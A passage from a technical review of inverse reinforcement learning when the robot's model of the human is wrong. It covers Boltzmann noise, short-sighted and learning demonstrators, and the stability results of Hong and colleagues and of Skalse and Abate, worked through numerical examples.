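An accurate reward matters more when circumstances change. Suppose a person can always get a prize by choosing one action, and the prize is worth either 1 or 2 points. A rational person takes it every time, so the robot can't learn its value from their choices. The robot must later decide for them whether to accept a gamble with a 40% chance of the prize and a 60% chance of losing a point. It needs to know the prize's value, because the gamble is worth −0.2 points on average if the prize is worth 1 and +0.2 if it is worth 2. Chan and colleagues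 use a similar construction to prove that in some environments a rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person reveals everything.

The Boltzmann-rational person sometimes passes up the prize, and does so less often when it is worth more. With β = 1, they take a 1-point prize 73% of the time, a 2-point prize 88% of the time and a 3-point prize 95% of the time. But the theorem assumes that the robot knows these probabilities exactly. To distinguish the two prizes, it would have to detect that the person passes up a 9-point prize 12 times in 100,000 and a 10-point prize 5 times. The robot also needs to know β.

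Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a particular bias. Their robot watches one optimal person and others who perform worse by at most a known amount. In a two-state example, the optimal person takes the first action and another person takes the second. The optimal person's choice shows only that the first action is at least as good as the second. If the robot also knows that the other person loses at most 0.2 points, it can infer that the second action is at most 0.2 points worse. The less optimal person adds information only by acting differently from the optimal one, and the smaller the known limit on their loss, the more reward functions the robot can rule out.

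In both studies, the robot needs outside knowledge of the person's failings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a similar condition for people who share a reward but discount the future differently. Earlier work had shown that, under a causal-entropy model, a robot that knows these people's discount factors can infer their reward up to a constant. The problem is harder when the discount factors are unknown.

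### The cost of assuming noise

Chan and colleagues next kept the simulated people's biases the same but had the robot wrongly assume that the people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The resulting errors were much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. The robot could even end up with a higher log loss than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

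In a grid example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the distant reward can't be much larger, because otherwise the person would have gone there.

This can be worse than learning nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the two rewards are similar or that the distant one is much larger. Its model predicts that a person will choose the nearby reward 95% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. The short-sighted person chooses it in both. After seeing that choice, the robot gives a 99% probability to the rewards being similar. Its log loss is 0.01 if they are similar and 4.56 if the distant one is much larger, for an average of 2.29. A robot that kept its prior would have a log loss of 0.69. So would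 a robot with the correct model, because that model predicts the same choice in both cases.

The robot's high log loss in this example comes mostly from overconfidence. If it had expected a noisier person, who chose the nearby reward 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, its average log loss would have been only 0.78. Chan and colleagues' result is for one fixed and fairly high β, and Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β to data improves inference even when people have systematic biases. Log loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas Shah and colleagues measured the reward the robot went on to earn. By that measure, a learner that wrongly assumed optimality did fairly well with biased people who were not noisy.

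A robot with roughly the right model avoided much of the harm. When it knew the type of bias but not its strength, it often did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it confused the two simplest kinds of short-sightedness, a short horizon and heavy discounting. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

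Chan and colleagues used simulations because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases and don't know the person's true reward. Each simulated person had a single bias, whereas real people have several at once. All the robots except the one that estimated weights chose among at most 64 rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that with an unrestricted set of rewards, short-sighted behaviour can leave so much ambiguity that the robot can't work out what a far-sighted person with the same reward would do. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this.

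### Limited foresight in real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied a model of limited foresight to recordings of real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In one simulated task, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The method learns one reward and several policies that add up this reward over different numbers of steps. It then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each state, which allows a person's foresight to vary between situations.

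On rounds it had not seen, the method's most likely action matched the person's 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred rewards changed much less. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, compared with about 0.80 and 0.87 between repeated runs of the new method.

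This doesn't show that short-sightedness is harmless to reward inference in real people. Kim and colleagues gave all the policies equal weight while learning the reward, and estimated the weights for each state only afterwards. Each policy also included a learned estimate of what would happen beyond its horizon, so it took the later future into account, unlike Chan and colleagues' short-sighted people. Agreement between two inferred rewards also doesn't show that either is what the participants wanted. A simple imitation model that inferred no reward predicted their actions best, at 69% and 79%.

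### People who are still learning

The simulated people in Chan and colleagues' study had fixed biases, but someone new to a task improves with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, had already found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than someone whose behaviour has settled.

In one example, a person chooses between two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the outcome is switched. At ε = 0.5, each button gives either fruit half the time, so someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, and their choice reveals nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who doesn't know this tends to repeat a choice after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other. They might repeat it 73% of the time in the first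 case and 27% in the second. If a robot starts with even odds and sees the beginner get a banana and press the same button again, it can assign a 73% probability to their preferring bananas. When the buttons are reliable, the experienced person is more informative, because even their first press is evidence of which fruit they prefer.

To make this inference, the robot has to keep track of what the person would have learned. For each candidate reward, it calculates how rewarding each round would have been, updates a simulated learner accordingly, and asks how likely that learner would be to behave as the person does next. Giles and Chan compared such learners with Boltzmann-rational people in several settings:

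- They constructed four rewards that lead to the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour. An experienced person therefore revealed nothing about which was correct. With a learner at β = 5, the robot eventually became certain of the right one.
- On a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners could be more informative at β = 2, but experienced people were more informative at β = 10.
- In small random environments, each demonstration from a learner contained less information, but 200 of them together contained more. An experienced person keeps demonstrating the same near-optimal behaviour, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

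The robot lost this benefit when it made the wrong assumption about the person. On the grid, it started with a probability of 4% on each reward. If it mistook a learner for an experienced person, or an experienced person for a learner, it had barely raised the probability of the true reward after 181 demonstrations. When it mistook a learner for an experienced person, the early demonstrations misled it most, and later ones misled it less as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers record their demonstrations.

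A robot could correctly model the person as learning but be wrong about how they learned. One parameter, λ, sets how far a learner relies on the rewards that followed an action instead of on estimates of the next state's value. When the true λ was 0.5, the robot gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme errors were about as harmful as assuming that the person wasn't learning. All the learners were simulated, and Giles and Chan point out that real people may not learn in this way.

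*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses theoretically what a robot can infer from a learner. It first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. Such a learner eventually reveals which action is best, but may reveal nothing else. Someone who always chooses the same action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all the actions are equally good, so no robot can tell these rewards apart.

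A learner whose choices approach the Boltzmann model reveals much more. In the case with only one state, the robot can record the fraction of the time p(a) that the person has chosen each action, and estimate the reward as

R(a) = (1/β) [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions]

up to a constant. If the person's own estimates of the rewards improve quickly enough, the robot's average error per step shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. The robot again has to know β, and the guarantee becomes weak when the person hardly ever chooses one of the actions.

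## How an error in the human model carries over into the inferred reward (2022 to 2024)

A robot that knows a person's bias exactly can sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one, but no real robot will have exact knowledge. Its designer has to hope that a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found in 2022 that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, and proved a condition under which the reward error stays small. Skalse and Abate used different definitions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and two further papers from 2024, and their conclusions became steadily more pessimistic.

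### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by its parameters θ, for example the number of points a goal is worth. The robot computes a maximum-likelihood estimate θ̃, and the reward error is its squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² from the true parameters θ*. Hong and colleagues assume that a robot with the correct human model would find only θ*, which sets aside the problem that many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

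For the error in the human model, they use the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the robot assumes:

D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a|s;θ) ln [π*(a|s;θ) / π̃(a|s;θ)]

The unit is the nat. If a person turns left 73% of the time and the model predicts 82%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. It is infinite if the person does something that the model considers impossible. Hong and colleagues combine the divergences from different states in two ways:

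- The *worst-case divergence* is the largest one over all states and all possible rewards.
- The *weighted divergence* is the average over the states the person visits, calculated only for the true reward.

A robot with a small worst-case divergence has a good model of the person everywhere, so it is especially worrying if its inference still fails. A small weighted divergence is easier to achieve, so a guarantee based on it is more useful.

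### A tiny model error with a huge reward error

The instability theorem covers any task with continuous actions. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person who differs from the model by a worst-case divergence of less than ε, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The demonstrations are in one sense typical of this person, because each observed action is the one they were most likely to take.

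Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). Small numbers are better when θ is near 0, and large numbers are better when θ is near 1. The robot assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. The real person fits this model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they overvalue the numbers in one tiny interval and are about a billion times as likely to pick from it as the model predicts.

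Suppose the interval is centred on 0.999 and is 10⁻¹² wide. (Hong and colleagues use an action of exactly 1, but their formula gives that action a reward of 0 for every θ below 1.) The robot sees the person pick 0.999 once and estimates that θ is close to 1. The true θ is close to 0, so the error is almost as large as it can be. Yet the worst-case divergence is only about 0.01 nats, because this person picks an action in the interval about once in 1,700 choices.

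The example is weak because the person hardly ever picks 0.999, even though it has the highest probability density. After thousands of choices, the robot would correctly estimate that θ is close to 0. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, and that these actions may not be typical of the person.

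The construction also depends on continuous actions. With only two actions, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%. If the robot's model assigns it 10%, the divergence is at least 0.51 nats, so the error is no longer small.

The theorem's lower bound on the squared reward error is half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards, but the proof supports only a quarter. For instance, if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot estimates 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25 for any true value. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the error can be large.

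### When small errors stay small

The stability theorem gives an upper bound on the average reward error over random sets of demonstrations:

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. When the logarithm of the probability of any one action in a given state is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The curve therefore has at most one peak and falls more and more steeply away from it.

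With unlimited data, the bound follows in two steps:

1. Because the curves bend, the true parameters fit the data worse than the robot's estimate does, by at least (c/2) ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² in average log-likelihood.
2. No model can predict a person's actions better on average than the person's own action probabilities do (Gibbs' inequality). The true parameters therefore fit worse than the estimate by at most the weighted divergence.

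Hong and colleagues instead end their proof by dropping a term that they treat as a KL divergence. The term isn't a KL divergence, because it averages over behaviour under one reward and compares probabilities under another. The two-step argument avoids this problem and requires log-concavity only for the robot's model, which the designer can examine, whereas the paper requires it for the real person too.

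The café example shows that c depends on how strong the person's preference could be. Let θ be how many points better coffee is than the park, and suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 turns left with log-odds θ. If θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.20 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If θ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the factor rises to about 300. A person with a strong preference turns the same way nearly every time, so a small error about their behaviour causes a large error in the inferred strength of that preference.

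Hong and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, making chocolate more rewarding will never make someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla switch to vanilla. But they also give a counterexample, in which a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid and going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move only if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, so some other move must be worth 6 points. If that is the only alternative, the person goes up 98% of the time at θ = 0, 27% at θ = 5 and 98% again at θ = 10. The probability of going up therefore peaks at both ends of the range, and a tiny error in the human model can decide which end the robot picks as its estimate of θ.

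Taken literally, the assumption also fails in any state where people behave the same way under every reward, such as a corridor with one sensible direction, because the curve there is flat. But the two-step argument only requires the curve to bend on average over the states that the person visits.

### What the bounds amount to in numbers

The stability theorem can be informative in a simple case. Suppose coffee is worth 1 point more than the park, so the person turns left 73% of the time. The robot wrongly believes that people also have a half-point inclination to turn left, so it would predict 82% for a 1-point preference. It therefore infers that coffee is worth only 0.5 points more, a squared error of 0.25. If θ is known to lie between 0 and 2, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.65.

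Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two of the biases in Chan and colleagues' study, false beliefs about what actions do and short-sightedness. Let |A| be the number of actions, R_max the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ_P the largest total difference, over all actions in all states, between the outcome probabilities the person believes in and those the robot assumes. The weighted divergence is then at most

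2 |A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

for false beliefs, and at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

for a person who discounts by γ* when the robot assumes γ̃.

With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and Δ_P = 0.01, the limit for false beliefs allows a divergence of 10 nats. A Δ_P of 0.01 is a very small error, equivalent to thinking that a move works 80.5% of the time when it works 80% of the time. Yet 10 nats is a very large divergence. Even a robot that assumed people choose among the five actions uniformly at random would diverge from any real person by at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The discount formula allows almost as much, 9.1 nats, when the person's factor is 0.89 and the robot assumes 0.9.

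Part of the problem is that the formula gives a loose bound. Under the same assumptions, the false belief can change each Q-value by at most 0.9 points, which can produce a divergence of at most 0.41 nats. Even this may not constrain the reward, because with c = 0.2 the stability theorem would still allow a squared error of about 4, or a distance of about 2, which is the whole range from −1 to 1.

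Hong and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, refining the human model will "monotonically improve" the learned reward. The theorem doesn't imply this, because a falling upper limit on the error still lets the error itself rise. Take the person who turns left 73% of the time, and compare two robots:

| Robot's assumed log-odds of turning left | Predicted at the true θ = 1 | Divergence | Inferred θ |
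|---|---|---|---|
| 4θ − 2 | 88% | 0.08 nats | 0.75 |
| θ + 0.5 | 82% | 0.02 nats | 0.50 |

Both models are log-concave. Replacing the upper model with the lower one cuts the divergence by almost three-quarters but doubles the inferred reward's distance from the true reward. Milli and Dragan had already found that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for reward inference.

### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

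The experiments test whether ordinary biases fit the adversarial example or the stability theorem. In three eight-by-four gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The robot was given every part of the reward except the goal's value, which it estimated as a number between 1 and 4.

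Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly overconfident about where their moves would take them, or increasingly short-sighted. The overconfident person headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer, and the short-sighted one preferred the waypoint. The divergence and the reward error both grew as either bias grew, and small divergences always came with small reward errors. In one gridworld, the reward error rose especially fast as the person's beliefs got worse. The divergence did too, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

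These results don't test the formula for false beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a goal worth 3 points, the formula allows a divergence of up to 750 nats when Δ_P = 0.01, so almost any result would be consistent with it.

A harder task used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions. The unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The robot received 10,000 observations at a time. Again, its estimates were better when the players were closer to its model of them.

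For a test with real behaviour, ten people, apparently colleagues at Berkeley, played a version with a simpler set of actions. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They then gave the robot a series of human models, each a mixture of a near-optimal player and this imitation. Both errors shrank as the mixture gave more weight to the imitation. The same pattern appeared when they kept the robot's model near-optimal and varied the person instead.

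This is encouraging, but the series of models ended with the exact policy that generated the data. A designer who improves a model step by step has no guarantee of reaching that policy, and may fix only one of two faults that had been cancelling each other out. The imitation also averages over ten players, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a robot applies one model to people who differ.

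### Which errors leave the reward equivalent

Skalse and Abate allow for more than one reward to fit the same policy. They treat a human model as a function from rewards to policies. The person follows one such function, g, and the robot assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the robot infers some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call f robust to the error if every reward the robot could infer is equivalent to R*.

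They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
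- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This makes some rewards arrive earlier or later without favouring any policy.
- **Redistribution** raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, so that the action's expected reward stays the same.

The three standard human models differ in the errors they tolerate:

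| The robot assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β only | Any person who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness only | Some others, with no simple description |
| Optimality | None | None |

A wrong β is tolerable even if the person's β depends on what they want. This extends the earlier point that changing the noise level only rescales the reward.

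An example shows the difference between the two standards. A person values the café at 2 points, the park at 1 and the library at 0, but goes to the café 60% of the time, the library 30% and the park 10%. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that the café is best. But it also infers that the library is better than the park, so it will take the person to the wrong place when the café is closed.

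Many biases violate even the weaker standard that a person takes the best action most often. For example, someone may reliably take the longer route to work, or a short-sighted person may always settle for a nearby reward.

None of the three models tolerates any error about the discount factor or what actions do, under either standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a small error of this kind to do little damage. An inferred reward could be nearly right even if its optimal policies differed slightly from those of the true reward, but a test of strict equivalence can't detect this.

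### A distance between rewards

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use STARC to measure how different two rewards are. STARC first replaces each reward with the smallest one that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from it, which removes everything those two transformations could add. It then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

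In the café example, the inferred reward ranks the right option first but is 0.56 away from the true reward. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is therefore a large error, though smaller than they suggest when they describe it as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two rewards are almost unrelated.

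The advantage of STARC is that it bounds regret, which here means how much true reward a robot can lose by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. The worst-case regret, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure that bounds regret from above and below in this way is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors.

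With this measure, the expectation from 2022 turned out to be wrong. If the robot assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the distance has no guaranteed upper bound below 0.5. The same is true for beliefs about what actions do.

For example, a person might choose between going straight home, which is worth nothing, and taking a detour, which earns 90.5 points at once and loses 100 points one step later. On reflection, they would discount later rewards by a factor of 0.91, which makes the detour worth 90.5 − 91 = −0.5. But they act as if the factor were 0.90, which makes it worth +0.5, so they usually take it. A robot that assumes they act on a factor of 0.91 concludes that the detour is better for them. If all the rewards were 100 times as large, the person would take the detour almost every time, and each detour would leave them 50 points worse off, with later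 rewards discounted at 0.91.

False beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose someone crossing a floor believes that it is slippery and that each move is equally likely to go straight ahead or diagonally to either side. They lose 1 point for moving straight right and gain 2 for moving diagonally right, and the corresponding moves left have the opposite values. They expect a step to the right to be worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = +1, so they head right. If the floor is actually dry and the robot assumes they know this, it infers that they like going right, even though going left would be better for them. A smaller mistake about slipping can cause the same error if the rewards for different outcomes nearly cancel.

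In a third result, Skalse and Abate prove that a human model is robust to small errors of any kind in the person's policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous model has this property when the distance between rewards is measured with STARC, and the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are both continuous. They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult.

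### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues give a bound that shrinks to zero as the discount error does, while Skalse and Abate prove that any discount error can be disastrous. Both results can hold because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which rules out the cases on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend. If two rewards led to the same behaviour, the assumption would require the reward halfway between them to make every action more probable, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1. Strong log-concavity therefore makes the reward unique, and it also means that distant parameters produce clearly different behaviour. If every reward is allowed, potential shaping always gives different rewards with identical behaviour, so the assumption doesn't hold for any positive c.

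Skalse and Abate object that reward functions are not unique in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that relying on the bound when the assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

The two groups also mean different things by a small reward error. Suppose one person likes coffee 0.01 points more than the park and another likes the park 0.01 points more than coffee. With β = 1, the first chooses coffee 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Hong and colleagues would consider the two rewards almost identical, but the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because the same thing happens when coffee is worth 10.01 points and the park 10.

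The distance between parameters is a reasonable measure if the size of the rewards is meaningful. If an inferred reward is within 0.01 points of the true one for every action in every state, a robot that plans with it loses at most 0.02/(1 − γ) points in total, or 0.2 points at γ = 0.9, in any environment. But behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a preference of 0.01 points at β = 1 produces the same behaviour as a preference of 10 points at β = 0.001, and reversing the 10-point preference would matter a great deal. STARC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

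All of Hong and colleagues' experiments had one unknown number, which may explain why they looked so reassuring. Suppose a goal worth 3 points is ten steps away, and the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.97. The person acts as if the goal were worth 3 × 0.97¹⁰, or 2.21 points now, so the robot infers that the goal is worth 2.71 points. If the person's factor is 0.90, the robot infers 1.28 points. The error in the inferred reward grows steadily with the error in the discount factor, because with a single unknown number the robot cannot infer large rewards that nearly cancel.

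Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. If only one transition in the environment can have a reward, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the designer has to be sure that the true reward satisfies the restriction. Their definition of robustness is strict, since confusing a single pair of very different rewards is enough to violate it. The theorems therefore don't show how often a realistic reward would be misread, and a handful of experiments with one parameter can't show it either.

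The two groups agree more about transfer to new environments than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues measured parameters instead of performance because some environments would amplify small disagreements between the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that under the standard models, when the human model is right, the ambiguity of the reward is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. They can't guarantee anything once the discount factor or the effects of actions change. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes an example where, with no limit on the size of rewards, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss in the new environment, so a robot can't use worst-case loss to choose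 between policies.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly extended existing guarantees by adding a wrong human model as a separate source of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this error from the one that arises when the robot's function class is too simple to represent the person's policy or Q-values. If the human model is wrong, the method still converges on a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. The paper's bounds cover errors in estimating the policy and the values, assuming the human model is right.

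*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the robot learns to predict, even when the robot's model of the person is misspecified. Some terms in the bound shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Another term depends on how far the person's behaviour is from the closest behaviour the robot's model can represent, and more data does not reduce it. The bound covers only behaviour, so reaching the reward still requires the step from behaviour to reward that Skalse and Abate found to be fragile.

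*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the human model from data instead of assuming one. It cites Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong human model "almost always" leads to a wrong reward. This overstates their result for the Boltzmann model, which can still identify the optimal policies for many people who don't fit it. For the mismatches that do cause errors, they prove only that some rewards will be inferred incorrectly.

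An error in the human model is easier to handle when the person behaves as the model would predict for a reward close to the true one, as someone slightly mistaken about the objective might. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model keeps the reward error below a given limit exactly when some sufficiently close reward explains the behaviour in this way. Their longer paper corrects the formula for how close it must be, roughly doubling the permitted distance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes that a single nearby reward explains an expert's behaviour under several different dynamics.

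A wrong discount factor generally doesn't fit this assumption. In the example with the 3-point goal, the robot assumed a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.97. When the goal was ten steps away, the robot could explain the person's behaviour with a goal worth 2.71 points. At twenty steps, it would need a goal worth 2.44 points, so no single substitute reward explains the behaviour at both distances.

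## Adjusting the noise level and spotting missing options or goals (2018 to 2026)

Designers can try to limit the damage that a simple human model does, since they can't count on having a model accurate enough to guarantee the right reward. Most attempts keep the Boltzmann model and adjust its rationality coefficient β. A lower β makes the robot learn less from a person's behaviour, which helps when the robot's explanation of that behaviour is wrong. It is hard to know when to lower β, because people can make consistent mistakes, and consistent behaviour looks like a strong preference.

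### Corrections that no known goal explains

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup over a table, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot's candidate rewards depend on the cup's height above the table but not on its distance from people. The push also lowers the cup slightly, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower. Keeping a probability for every candidate reward doesn't prevent this error, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds a check on whether any candidate explains the push.

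The check relies on effort. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push probably had another purpose. The robot makes the comparison in three steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates how the features it knows about, such as the cup's height, would change.
2. It finds the weakest push u* that would have changed those features by the same amount.
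3. It estimates β from the difference in effort between the actual push u and u*:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, and only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. A push of 1 unit down and 3 units sideways has ‖u‖² = 10. The downward part alone would have changed the height by the same amount with ‖u‖² = 1, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 9), or 0.11. If the sideways part is 0.3 units instead, β̂ is 11.

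To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. The recordings show which values of β̂ are typical when a push does or does not concern a feature the robot knows about. For each new push, the robot calculates the probability q that it concerns a known feature, and scales its learning accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old − α q (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The vector θ holds the cost of each feature, Φ_planned and Φ_corrected are the feature totals along the planned and bent paths, and α is the step size. At q = 1 the robot learns as usual, and at q = 0 it ignores the push.

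The recordings came from 12 people, who pushed the arm to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers could make the same push relevant or irrelevant by changing the robot's list of features afterwards. The estimated β was significantly higher for relevant pushes and close to zero for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have made false inferences from them.

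In the user study, another 12 people corrected the arm as it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and not in the other. Every participant worked with an ordinary learner and with one that estimated β. When the model lacked the relevant feature, the robot's path ended up significantly closer to the desired one if it estimated β (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the two learners did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not find it significantly better at completing the task. This is expected, since a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn from it what the person wanted. The study used the same arm and the same kinds of correction as the recordings, so it doesn't show how well the typical values of β̂ carry over to other tasks.

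### What a low β can and can't reveal

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to complete demonstrations. Here there is time to evaluate every combination of feature weights θ and noise level β, so the robot updates a joint belief over both with Bayes' rule. All the weight vectors have the same magnitude, which keeps the effect of β separate from the size of the reward. The more probability the robot assigns to values of β near zero, the closer its belief about the weights stays to its prior.

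In their examples, the robot's model had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β. After a real person demonstrated the same thing, it inferred the right weights and a lower β. The last demonstration perfectly kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the features. The robot's belief then spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

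The best response to a low β depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one carrying out a task it already knows could ignore the input.

The robot can't tell from a low β alone why the person's behaviour fits badly. It may estimate a low β for someone with a tremor even when they are pushing towards a goal it knows about. In that case the robot should average several pushes, but if the person's goal is missing from the ones it considers, it should find out what that goal is.

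A missing goal can also produce a high β. Suppose the person pushes the cup straight down because a lamp hangs over the table. The push is an efficient way to lower the cup, so the robot confidently learns to keep cups near tables, even where there is no lamp. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, calls this the method's greatest drawback and expects it to be worse for robots that consider more kinds of reward, since one of them may always fit. More varied input would help, because a wrong reward is less likely to explain all of it.

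More of the same input can make the robot's inference worse. For example, the user who believes that a cart's left and right controls are swapped presses "right" to reach the left-hand goal. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to this user pressing the intended button 60% or 90% of the time. After five presses of "right" in a row, it assigns an 87% probability to the 90% figure and a 98% probability to the wrong goal. Because the robot estimates β from the same presses it uses to infer the goal, it rates a confused user as more reliable.

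### Options the person never considered

A robot can know every goal a person might have and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

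If the person chooses an option that the robot assumed was unavailable, the error is obvious and the robot can fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues classify the errors that are harder to notice. The letter in each class shows whether the best option was available to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's set of options (B). The number shows whether the robot's set leaves out options the person had (1), includes options the person lacked (2), or does both (3). There is no B1, because a set that only leaves options out contains nothing the person lacked.

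An invented version of the peanut example shows how the classes differ. Three packs cost $1, $2 and $3, and the more expensive ones have flashier packaging. The robot assigns equal probability to each extra dollar making a pack 1 point worse for the shopper ("thrifty") or 1 point better ("flashy"), and it assumes β = 1. The shopper is thrifty and buys the cheapest pack they notice.

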